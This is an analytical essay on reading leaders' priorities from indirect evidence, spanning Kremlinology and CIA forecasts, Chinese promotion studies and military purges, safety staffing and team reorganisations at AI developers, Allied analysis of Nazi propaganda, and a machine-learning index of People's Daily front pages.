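In 1958, a small group of Kremlinologists concluded from published texts that the Soviet and Chinese parties were in an increasingly bitter struggle. Many political scientists dismissed the idea because they had long written that the communist bloc was united. The work also met "furious" opposition inside the CIA and elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to the CIA's history of its leadership studies. The Kremlinologists were right, and by the early 1960s the split was obvious. This is probably the best result from the close reading of communist texts, but it concerned a dispute in which both parties published their arguments, whereas the losing side in a dispute inside the Kremlin usually couldn't publish anything.

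### The CIA's review of its own forecasts

Garthoff's *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy* reviews the CIA's political analysis from the 1940s to 1991. The agency rarely had inside information about Soviet politics, so outside scholars could often do just as well. The table combines some of the forecasts Garthoff describes with one from the CIA's *Khrushchev at 70* (1964).

| Date of forecast | What CIA analysts expected | What happened |
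|---|---|---|
| January 1948 | Molotov would probably succeed Stalin | Malenkov came first, then Khrushchev |
| March 1953 | Soviet policy would continue much as before | Within a month, Stalin's successors announced an amnesty and began a "peace offensive" abroad |
| April 1964 | Khrushchev's position no longer depended on successful policies | His colleagues removed him in October |
| April 1982 | Kirilenko or Konstantin Chernenko would probably succeed Brezhnev | Yuri Andropov did |
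| April 1991 | A coup was possible and would probably fail | A coup failed in August |

The last forecast was good, but by then the Soviet Union was much more open. The agency also wrote detailed studies of Beria's fall, but only afterwards.

In 1958 Abbott Smith, a senior CIA official, reviewed the previous seven years of estimates on the Soviet Union. The agency had been right about the party's continued control and the importance of heavy industry and the military. Its worst errors were all political, and Smith blamed them on a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. Analysts had formed a picture of the country, and "whatever happened had to be made to fit into that picture". Smith still concluded that it was better to err on the side of expecting no change. An analyst who always predicts that the leader will still be there next year will usually be right, but will miss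 every change of leader, which is what her readers most want to know about.

Khrushchev's removal was such an event. *The Soviet Political Scene* (CIA, 1964), written that December, admitted that by all outward signs his control of the secret police had appeared as strong as ever until he fell. The analysts concluded that the police chiefs must have known about the plot and concealed it mainly by carrying on as usual. If so, a more careful reading of rank and protocol would not have helped, because the plotters' safety depended on nothing looking different. Toon told the White House that an American official could hardly have known what Khrushchev himself did not know.

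### Who holds power and what they will do with it

It was clear immediately after Khrushchev's removal in 1964 that Leonid Brezhnev had taken over the party and Alexei Kosygin the government. President Johnson's advisers also wanted to know what the change meant for Soviet policy.

On 16 October 1964 the CIA's director, John McCone, told President Johnson that the official explanation for Khrushchev's removal, his age and health, was a cover. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) records McCone's reasoning. He would have expected Khrushchev's policies to continue if Khrushchev had kept a seat on the Presidium, the party's top committee. Because Khrushchev had lost it, McCone assumed that a deep disagreement lay behind the removal and that some policy would change, probably through an effort to settle the quarrel with China. He called this conjecture. The next day, however,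 he said that Khrushchev's wish to put consumer goods ahead of heavy industry and the military had "undoubtedly" been the final trigger for his removal.

By December the agency's analysts were less sure. Most reports of Khrushchev's removal didn't give the division of resources as an immediate cause, and the clearest issue seemed to be his personal power. His colleagues complained that he announced policies before they had agreed to them, and that he relied on favourites such as his son-in-law. The analysts expected domestic policy to be at least as liberal as before. Another CIA paper, *Implications of the Fall of Khrushchev for Soviet Military Policy*, judged that the case against him "almost certainly" included his plans for dividing resources between civilian and military uses.

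Later events did not settle which motive mattered most, but they counted against McCone's forecast about China. By 1969 the CIA described China as a great-power enemy of the Soviet Union. According to Garthoff, the agency saw more continuity than change in Soviet policy in mid-1965, but by 1966 it thought the leadership had become more receptive to the military's claims on resources. An analyst interpreting the removal after a few months could therefore have reached a different conclusion from one interpreting it after two years.

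Conquest argued that Soviet leaders took up policies mainly to beat their rivals. If so, the members of a faction didn't have to agree about much. The group that tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957 included Malenkov, whom Conquest classed as a liberal, and the reactionary Molotov. An outsider who knew only that the group had lost could not have predicted whether Soviet policy would become more or less liberal.

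People made the opposite mistake about Mikhail Gorbachev's appointment in 1985. Shortly beforehand, Toon predicted that little would change whoever took over, because the main candidates had belonged to the collective leadership for years. He had good evidence about their careers, but couldn't tell from it what Gorbachev would want once in charge.

Analysts still disagreed about Gorbachev's aims after he had begun to replace officials. In November 1987 a US intelligence estimate judged that he was removing people who resisted change because he wanted to revitalise the country. The director of the National Security Agency dissented, arguing that Gorbachev was using reform to carry out a purge. Robert Gates of the CIA also saw the reforms as a means to power. Both interpretations fitted the dismissals equally well, but the first made it more likely that Gorbachev would pursue reforms that weakened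 him. Over the next two years he cut back the party apparatus on which his power had rested. This favours the first interpretation, though he may not have expected to lose so much power.

### Promotion and economic growth in China

China has enough promotions for a statistical study. The party moves provincial leaders regularly and publishes economic figures for the provinces they run, so researchers can test whether it rewards them for economic growth. Economists used the same approach to study the choice of freeway routes.

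Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied 254 party secretaries and governors who served in 28 Chinese provinces between 1979 and 1995. They recorded whether each leader was promoted, stayed at the same level or left office. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in the latest year, which makes sense if the party was trying to judge ability rather than short-term luck. Li and Zhou concluded that the party used its control over careers to encourage growth.

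Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) reached a different conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. They studied members of the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior officials, at the party congresses from 1982 to 2002. They measured success by rank within this elite, which they partly inferred from the order of names. The party lists full members by the number of brushstrokes in their surnames, which hides their rank, but lists the alternate members below them by votes received. Shih and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the ranks that the lists left out.

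They found no evidence at any of the congresses that growth led to a higher rank. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders all mattered. They identified ties from shared birthplaces, schools and workplaces, much as Shryock's biographers had done, but they tested whether these ties predicted rank instead of assuming it.

If Li and Zhou are right, the party gave growth real weight when it filled powerful provincial posts. Shih and colleagues' results would imply instead that leaders used promotions to reward allies and raise revenue, and that China's growth had other causes.

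But the studies didn't measure quite the same thing. A governor who becomes party secretary of the same province counts as promoted in Li and Zhou's data, although the move may hardly affect their rank in the Central Committee. A link between growth and promotion could also come from favouritism, if well-connected officials get the provinces already growing fastest. In *Political Selection in China*, Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that among provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, growth improved the chance of promotion only for those with ties to the top leadership.

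In *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan compared officials who ran provinces, prefectures (the level below) and counties. Economic performance mattered more for promotion at the lower levels than at the higher ones, even after they allowed for political connections. They argued that this lets the leadership get growth without creating rivals, because successful county chiefs don't threaten the people at the top the way a successful provincial secretary might.

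Selection at lower levels could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the party promotes only the best-performing tenth of officials at each step, starting with county chiefs. By the time the survivors run provinces, they may all be good at producing growth, and the small differences between them no longer predict who rises further. A researcher who studied only provinces would find no link between growth and promotion, even though nobody could have reached that level without producing growth. A researcher could test this explanation against Landry and colleagues' account by studying provincial leaders who arrived by other routes, such as a career in a ministry, because their ability to produce growth probably varies more.

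### The removal of China's top commanders

Statistical studies can reveal little about the few people at the top, where analysts still depend on public absences and the wording of editorials. General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, stopped appearing in public after 11 March 2025. On 17 October the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled him and eight other senior officers, including Miao Hua, who had been in charge of political work in the armed forces. The ministry accused them of serious breaches of discipline and of crimes involving very large sums of money. On 24 January 2026 it announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the seven people appointed to the commission in 2022, only Xi Jinping, its chairman, and Zhang Shengmin, who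 ran its anti-corruption body, remained in good standing.

During 2025 some commentators abroad thought Xi was losing control of the army. He Weidong and Miao had both served in Fujian, the province where Xi spent much of his early career, so their fall looked like a victory for Zhang Youxia. Zhang's own fall three months after the expulsions makes that inference hard to defend, though it was reasonable given their biographies. Zhang's ties to Xi hadn't protected him either, although their fathers had fought together in the civil war and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age.

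Analysts also disagreed about why Xi had turned on Zhang. One explanation was corruption, which fits earlier scandals in weapons procurement. However, if many senior officers had taken bribes, even a true charge might not explain why Xi acted against these officers at this time. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission, which suggests a conflict over power. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States, but many specialists doubted it. K. Tristan Tang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argued that Zhang had disagreed with Xi over how quickly to train the forces for joint operations, which an invasion of Taiwan would require.

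These explanations imply different priorities. Removing corrupt officers could mean Xi wants an army that can fight. Removing Zhang and Liu, two of the few senior officers with combat experience, could mean he values obedience more than skill. On Tang's account, he wants the army ready sooner than his generals thought possible. Some analysts thought the vacancies made an attack on Taiwan less likely in the near term, because few experienced commanders remained to lead one. Others worried that nobody was left who would tell Xi an attack was a bad idea.

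The removals are strong evidence that Xi could dismiss almost anyone in uniform, but much weaker evidence of what he wanted the army for. Replacements may reveal more, because they require a choice between candidates. When the party replaced He Weidong as vice-chairman in October 2025, the commission's two remaining ordinary members were Liu, a field commander, and Zhang Shengmin, the anti-corruption chief. The party chose Zhang Shengmin. This looks like a preference for discipline over battlefield experience, but if Liu was already under suspicion, the party may have had only one candidate.

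## Staff at AI developers

AI developers publish no list of the people who work on safety, whereas Kremlinologists knew who held which post. Counts of OpenAI's safety staff by insiders and outsiders range from 15 to about 200, mostly because the people counting defined safety jobs differently.

### Who counts as safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone working to make AI safe could perhaps fit on one airliner. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, says Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Olson called this a rough estimate. Mentat notes that the column does not make clear how Olson counted staff or defined a safety role.

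Safety staff are probably a small minority whatever the method. If Olson missed half of them, their average share would still be below 7%. But the differences between companies are large. Mentat mentions two or three safety staff at xAI and about 200 at OpenAI, without giving a source for either. If the 373 includes both groups, OpenAI has more than half the total, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

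A survey of the whole field in September 2025 produced much lower figures: 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, plus 10 people working on governance at each of the first two. The survey covered teams that worked full-time on technical safety, and estimated their size partly from the developers' research agendas and publications. This makes the estimates vulnerable to the publication filter, because a team that stopped publishing would seem to shrink even if nobody left.

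When a reader said that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked small, the author agreed that they might be. Both companies had been growing quickly, and many of their employees might work on safety only some of the time. If 100 engineers each spend a fifth of their week on safety, they do as much safety work as 20 full-time researchers. That is more than the survey found at OpenAI, but the survey would count none of these engineers.

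### Kolter's testimony

In May 2026 Zico Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* lists the groups he described:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
- The preparedness team deals with OpenAI's framework for severe risks.
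- The alignment team helps to train models to follow human values.
- The model policy team writes the "model spec", which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

This is close to the broad definition of safety work. The survey's 15 researchers and Kolter's 200 people could therefore both be about right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, used a narrower category, people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been doing this safety work and that about 16 of them remained by August 2024.

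| Count for OpenAI | Number | People included |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before the exits of 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on AGI safety |
| Kokotajlo, August 2024 | About 16 | The same |
| Field survey, September 2025 | 25 | 15 technical researchers and 10 people on governance |
| Kolter, May 2026 | About 200 | Staff working on safety, including guardrails and model policy |

These numbers can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff grew, even though the figure in the last row is twelve times the one in the second row, from less than two years earlier.

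Kolter's testimony may not independently confirm the 200 that Mentat gives for OpenAI. Kolter had good access to the company, since he joined its board in August 2024 and leads its safety panel. But he is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, where Fortune (2025) describes him as director of the machine learning department. He presumably got the number from OpenAI and didn't count the staff himself. If Olson also got it from OpenAI, the two figures have the same source. Mentat's summary has no date, so its 200 could also come from the testimony.

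The close match is a small reason to suspect a common source, because people who independently count a group with no agreed boundary usually get different answers, as the survey's author and Kolter did. Until somebody explains where the earlier figure came from, it seems best to treat 200 as one piece of evidence.

Kolter was under oath, so a false answer could have had serious consequences for him. But "work on safety" is loose enough that a company could truthfully give many different numbers. An outsider would learn more from the size of each group on his list.

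Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500 in March 2026, without naming a source. On that figure, Kolter's 200 people would be 4.4% of the company. That share is low for such a broad count, but the 4,500 include salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

For the same reason, the headcounts can't test the defence that safety research needs people more than compute. That defence could explain a 6% compute share if safety researchers made up about 17% of the research payroll. Assuming all 200 of OpenAI's safety staff were researchers on average pay, they would make up 17% of that payroll if the company had about 1,200 researchers, but only 6% if it had about 3,300.

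### What job openings measure

Job advertisements are easier to count than employees. Denain and Hutcheson took the positions that Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising in early March 2026, sorted them by type of work, and compared some of the shares with those of a year earlier.

| Share of openings | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
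|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Helping customers to adopt AI (part of the above) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | – | 12% | – | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising four times as many sales positions as research positions. Openings measure how a company wants to grow, so OpenAI did not necessarily employ four times as many salespeople as researchers. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, including 300 researchers and 100 salespeople, and advertises 100 positions in Anthropic's proportions, with 12 in research and 31 in sales. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, it will have 312 researchers and 131 salespeople, which is still more than two researchers for every salesperson.

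Job openings are closer to a marginal allocation, but some only replace people who have left. The number of openings listed also depends on how long each position takes to fill. If a company hires 60 researchers and 60 salespeople a year, and a research position stays open for six months but a sales position for two, its hiring page will show about 30 research openings and 10 sales openings on an average day. Research jobs probably take longer to fill, in which case OpenAI's hiring favoured sales even more than its openings did. On the other hand, a company may approach well-known researchers directly and never advertise the job.

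Another count suggests that the exact percentages depend on the date and method of collection. Lindsay's Newsletter's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* puts sales at about 40% of openings at both companies. Its title gives 708 openings across three developers, but Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply about 700 at OpenAI alone, where 21 chip-related openings made up 3% of the total. The newsletter reports hardware and chip openings only at Google DeepMind, so it probably covers a different date or an incomplete list.

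Comparisons between companies are also difficult because developers rely on outside staff for different kinds of work. The newsletter found that only 6% of Google DeepMind's openings were in sales, but Google's own salespeople sell DeepMind's models. Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 openings at xAI for people who label or produce training data, a job that other developers mostly give to outside firms. If a developer with 1,000 employees and 30 safety staff hired 500 labellers directly, the share of its staff working on safety would drop from 3% to 2%, although it had taken nobody off safety work.

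Neither count gives a full breakdown of safety openings, which are probably spread across research, engineering and policy. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, adding people mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. About 156 of the 3,500 additional employees would have to work on safety to keep OpenAI's safety share at 4.4%. If none did, the share would fall to 2.5%. Some of the new researchers may well work on safety, so a second count by Kolter's method would be more informative than the plan.

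### Resignations

Most of the departures that outsiders notice at AI developers are resignations, which are better evidence of what the employee thought of the company than of what the company wanted. Dismissals of Soviet officials were more useful evidence of the leadership's priorities because the leadership decided on them.

Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 of OpenAI's 30 AGI safety staff left within several months. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in the company, so he was not a neutral observer. But Goldman names 12 people who had left, including Kokotajlo. If all 12 were among the original 30, readers can check most of the departures without relying on his memory.

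Whether 14 exits are a lot depends on how many people would have left anyway. If each of the 30 had a 15% chance of leaving in that period, independently of the others, 14 or more would leave by luck about once in 25,000. If the chance was 30%, it would happen about 4% of the time. The higher rate could apply to the months after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, when rivals wanted the same researchers. People also follow their friends and managers out, which makes large clusters of exits more common. The best comparison would be with OpenAI's other research teams over the same months, but Kokotajlo gave no figures for them.

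The reasons people gave for leaving are also informative. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo thought people were individually giving up, though he couldn't speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

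Some of those who left OpenAI continued to work on AI elsewhere. The newsletter Obsolete reports that John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024, and that Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November and later joined a start-up. A safety researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces OpenAI's count of safety researchers but not the industry's.

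Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards. In a letter quoted by Intelligibberish, Sharma wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". Public exits are a skewed sample of departures, because people who leave for better pay have little reason to explain their decision publicly.

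A count of departing safety staff would have left out the best-known resignation of 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and the post announcing it had 159 million views (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives Coxon's reason as concern that AI could cause human extinction. But Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on capabilities, specifically on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The resignation therefore slightly raised the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety.

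A company's response to resignations is better evidence of its priorities than the resignations themselves. If ten safety researchers leave and the company replaces all ten within six months, it has chosen to keep the team at its old size. If it hires product engineers instead, it has moved those positions from safety to product work. Kokotajlo counted only people who had already been working on AGI safety, so his count doesn't show how many replacements OpenAI hired.

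### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

A company, not its employees, is responsible for a decision to close a team. According to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety that year and replaced the division with three groups: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. It dissolved Superalignment within months, despite having promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and later made several more changes.

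| Team | End | What happened to the members |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned, and some members moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Late 2024 | About half left the company |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned all seven |
| Preparedness | July 2026 (disputed) | Nobody appears to have lost a job |

Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on AGI Readiness, testified at the Musk trial. Her team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly worried that a few companies might end up controlling most of it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and became "more like a product-focused organization". At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team. According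 to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her estimate that about half the team left.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, so they expected her to help their case, but some of what she said didn't. She agreed under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's own company, though she called this speculative. She had also signed the 2023 letter asking for Altman's return, because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

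Kolter answered that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, had acknowledged in 2024 that some former Superalignment members could work on similar projects in their new teams. Some of the two teams' work therefore probably continued.

The word "some" is compatible with a large loss of capacity. Suppose a company dissolves a team of 20, half of them leave, and six of the remaining ten continue their old research in other teams. The company would have lost 70% of the team's capacity unless it hired more people. Kolter's statement would still be true of this company, and so would Campbell's complaint that people who wanted to do this work had nowhere to do it. To find out what happened at OpenAI, an outsider could track the former members by name and check what they worked on a year later.

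Mission Alignment was much smaller, with seven people out of about 4,500 at OpenAI, or about 0.2%. Closing the team therefore barely affected OpenAI's staffing, whatever the effect on the team's purpose. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the members to other divisions and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist.

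### Who has the authority after a reorganisation

The dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team is more about authority than staff numbers. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and gave its subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for these subjects all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW points out that the two accounts largely agree on the new arrangement. They disagree about whether it is still a team.

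A headcount would show no change here, since the same people could be doing the same tests. A developer could reasonably spread them out, because the engineers building the model may never read a central team's warnings, and specialists who sit with those engineers may catch a problem earlier. CTech quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

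However, a specialist may then depend on colleagues who want to release the model on time, and outsiders have more trouble telling who decided that a model was safe enough. If Jain can stop a release, and the specialists' pay and promotion depend on her, the change may have done little harm to safety. If their pay and promotion depend instead on the managers building the models, the specialists have lost some independence, even though they all still have jobs.

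Preparedness had already changed leaders several times. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, who set the team up, to another research role. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run the team. He held the job for about five months and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. That subject may be at least as important, so his move doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI valued his work less.

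OpenAI also made many other changes in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer left, as did several people from the safety and alignment teams, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. TNW cites a count of 12 executives who left that year and notes that the company closed its video app, Sora. The changes to safety teams may be part of this wider reorganisation. But four safety teams affected in a little over two years is a lot, even if the last was only rearranged, and a team that expects to be next may find it hard to recruit or plan long projects.

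### When a team changes direction because of its results

Research teams also drop work because it isn't succeeding. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving workable.

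Lindsey's explanation implies that one kind of safety research shrank at Anthropic because the team had changed its beliefs about what would work. An outsider who saw only the reduction might have concluded that Anthropic cared less about safety. Lindsey's explanation is fairly credible because the team didn't leave safety for product development, and researchers seldom enjoy announcing that their original goal was too hard. OpenAI's explanation for rearranging Preparedness concerned where safety staff should work, not which research had failed.

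The 18-month limit is harder to interpret. The team may think that powerful models will arrive soon and that slower research would come too late, or it may be under pressure to produce tools that Anthropic can use. Either reason would make it prefer quick results, but the two would lead to different choices about a slow project that could make future models much safer without being useful for current ones. An analyst should therefore watch whether anyone at Anthropic still has time for such projects.

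## Public statements compared with conduct

Few public statements about priorities seem as candid as Lindsey's. Most speakers want something from their audience, so analysts have to work out which statements reveal the speaker's priorities. Nazi propaganda is an unusually good test of whether they can, because the propagandists lied routinely and the Allies later captured records of what German leaders had privately thought.

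### From wording to policy in Nazi broadcasts

During the Second World War, a unit of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated American radio, monitored German broadcasts and newspapers. The CIA's *FBIS Against the Axis* describes many of the unit's analysts as first-rate academics. One was Hans Speier, a German émigré who had been in New York studying German war propaganda.

Early analysts looked for fixed rules that connected a type of propaganda with a type of action. Before Germany invaded Poland, for example, its newspapers printed stories about Polish cruelty to Germans. A rule based on such stories fails if the propagandists skip them before the next invasion or print them for another reason. The political scientist Alexander George described a more flexible method in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956). The analyst asks what the propagandist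 wanted to achieve with the wording, then what the leaders must have believed or planned for that aim to make sense. To test each step, she imagines how the propaganda would have differed if the leaders had believed something else.

Propagandists have good reason to prepare their own public for actions that would shock it. George's examples include a declaration of war and the trial of the regime's own leaders. Good news, such as a victory or a bigger food ration, needs no preparation, and leaders who doubt that an offensive will succeed may prefer not to raise hopes. Silence can therefore mean that nothing is planned, that good news is coming, or that the leaders doubt their plan will succeed.

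George's book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) reconstructs 20 cases and compares the analysts' inferences with German records. The CIA's review of the book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, praises British analysts for their work on the weapon that became the V-1 flying bomb. In 1943 German propaganda promised retaliation for Allied bombing. The British assumed that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would not deliberately mislead Germans about something they cared about so much, and concluded that Germany had a new weapon. They also thought he would make the promise no more than three months before the weapon was expected to be ready, because people would lose faith in it if they had to wait too long. This let them estimate when German leaders expected to have the weapon.

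The physical evidence was harder to interpret. The British Air Ministry thought that installations in northern France were launching sites, but the missiles took so long to arrive that some senior officers suspected a hoax to distract Allied bombers. The first V-1s hit England in June 1944, months later than German leaders had hoped. Goebbels recorded in September 1943 that, according to Hitler, British raids had delayed preparations by four to eight weeks. The broadcasts could reveal only what the leaders expected, and the leaders were wrong about the date. But leaders' expectations are often more useful than outcomes for inferring their priorities.

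### How the inferences fared against German records

After Japan executed captured American airmen, Allied analysts had to judge whether Germany would do the same, and they inferred that it would not. Goebbels's diary entry for 10 May 1943 supports their inference, because it records that Hitler had no such intention and that the German press must not suggest otherwise. But the inference did not hold for long, because a year later Goebbels publicly encouraged Germans to take revenge on Allied airmen who had been shot down.

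In the spring of 1943 the FCC's analysts also expected no German offensive in Russia on the scale of the previous two summers. But an appraisal from Washington that reached General Eisenhower's headquarters in late May predicted a German attack on a "monstrous" scale. Hitler's March orders had mentioned only taking the initiative in certain sectors, and the one offensive, at Kursk in July, was limited to a single part of the front. George counted this in the analysts' favour. A stricter judge might give them only partial credit, because Germany committed more than 700,000 troops at Kursk.

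A third inference, about Brazil, is harder to judge. The analysts noticed a change in German broadcasts to Brazil in 1942 and thought it might precede action. Hitler had authorised a submarine attack in Brazilian waters that May, and in August German torpedoes sank several Brazilian ships. But George found no document connecting the broadcasts with the naval plans, so the timing is the only evidence that the analysts were right.

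The analysts did badly on North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. According to the CIA review, nobody had told them to look for German concern about the region, so they kept searching for signs that Germany feared a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. The American analysts also did less well than the British on the V-1.

George found records that confirmed many of the inferences, but he could score only those he could check against surviving records. If analysts made 100 inferences and he could check 60, of which 48 were right, the success rate would be 80% among the scored inferences but anywhere from 48% to 88% overall. For the 1956 article, George also selected cases in which some verification was possible, so they illustrate the method better than they show how often it worked.

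Other research supports the first step of the reasoning, from wording to propaganda aim. Doob (1950), in *Goebbels' Principles of Propaganda*, compared Goebbels's diary with German newspapers and broadcasts. In a diary entry dated 13 November, Goebbels wrote that the English had expected German morale to collapse on the 11th, the anniversary of the 1918 armistice, and had been disappointed. The next day a Nazi official told radio listeners that the enemy's key dates had passed. The diary gives much weaker support to the second step, from propaganda aim to policy, because Goebbels could follow his propaganda plan closely without knowing what the army intended.

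Terrazas (2021) explains in *Propanal* that George trusted the second step on the grounds that propaganda can mislead in places but cannot achieve its purpose if it loses all connection with real policy. This is plausible for propaganda that has to prepare people for something, but less so for a surprise attack, because generals can give their orders in secret.

The monitoring service later became part of the CIA. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops began entering Korea, it inferred from an unusual Chinese propaganda campaign that they numbered at least 100,000. A government that planned to send only a token force would have had little reason to rouse its whole population. Other intelligence organisations were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". The true number was probably above 200,000.

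Internal reviews also concluded that propaganda analysis would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with Moscow in 1948, perhaps several weeks in advance. This is much weaker evidence than the Korean estimate, because the reviewers already knew what had happened and which clues to look for. The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence thought it "dangerous" to draw conclusions from propaganda analysis about anything except the propaganda. Even the monitoring service warned its readers to test inferences against other evidence. Terrazas reports that a study from RAND, an American research organisation, recommended keeping propaganda analysts separate from political analysts, so that agreement between them would count as evidence.

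### A model that learns what belongs on the front page

One criticism of the FCC's analysts was that they counted too little. The economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong automated the counting for the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. *Reading China* (2019) presents their Policy Change Index, which covers 1951 to early 2019.

Their model, a neural network, reads five years of articles and learns to predict which ones the editors put on the front page. Because space there is limited, an editor who gives it to steel production has to put something else inside. A front page is therefore closer to a budget than most public statements are. Chan and Zhong test the model on articles it has not seen, first from the same five years and then from the next quarter. They measure its accuracy with the F1 score,

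F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's front-page predictions that are correct, and R is the share of actual front-page articles that it identifies. The index is the absolute difference between the two F1 scores.

Suppose the first test contains 100 front-page articles. The model predicts that 100 articles belong on the front page and is right about 80, so P, R and F1 are all 0.8. The next quarter also has 100 front-page articles, and the model again predicts 100 but is right about only 50, so F1 falls to 0.5 and the index is 0.3. Chan and Zhong explain in an article for MLconf, a machine-learning conference, that they were looking for such a drop, which engineers normally regard as a failure.

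An analyst can't tell from the number alone what the government now wants, and has to read the articles the model got wrong. If the model predicted class struggle on the front page and the editors chose factory output, the direction of the change is fairly clear. Some errors will have nothing to do with priorities. An epidemic, for example, can produce front pages unlike any in the previous five years even if the government's priorities haven't changed.

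The Policy Change Index project page argues that changes in Chinese propaganda often come before changes in policy. Before the market reforms that followed Mao Zedong's death, the government spent considerable effort promoting the idea of reform and mobilising resources for it. County officials had to be told about a new programme before they could carry it out. Rush similarly argued that Soviet leaders had to let their supporters know what they wanted.

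The index performed well on historical data. According to the South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily*, it detected the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958. It also rose after Mao's death in 1976 and fell in 1978, when the party settled on reform.

Historical data are an easy test, however, because the original index covers 273 quarters of a turbulent history, and someone who looks for an explanation of a jump will usually find one. False alarms also matter. Suppose a policy change follows 10 of every 100 quarters, and the index jumps in 8 of those 10 but also in 9 of the other 90. It would catch 80% of the changes, but 9 of its 17 jumps would be false alarms.

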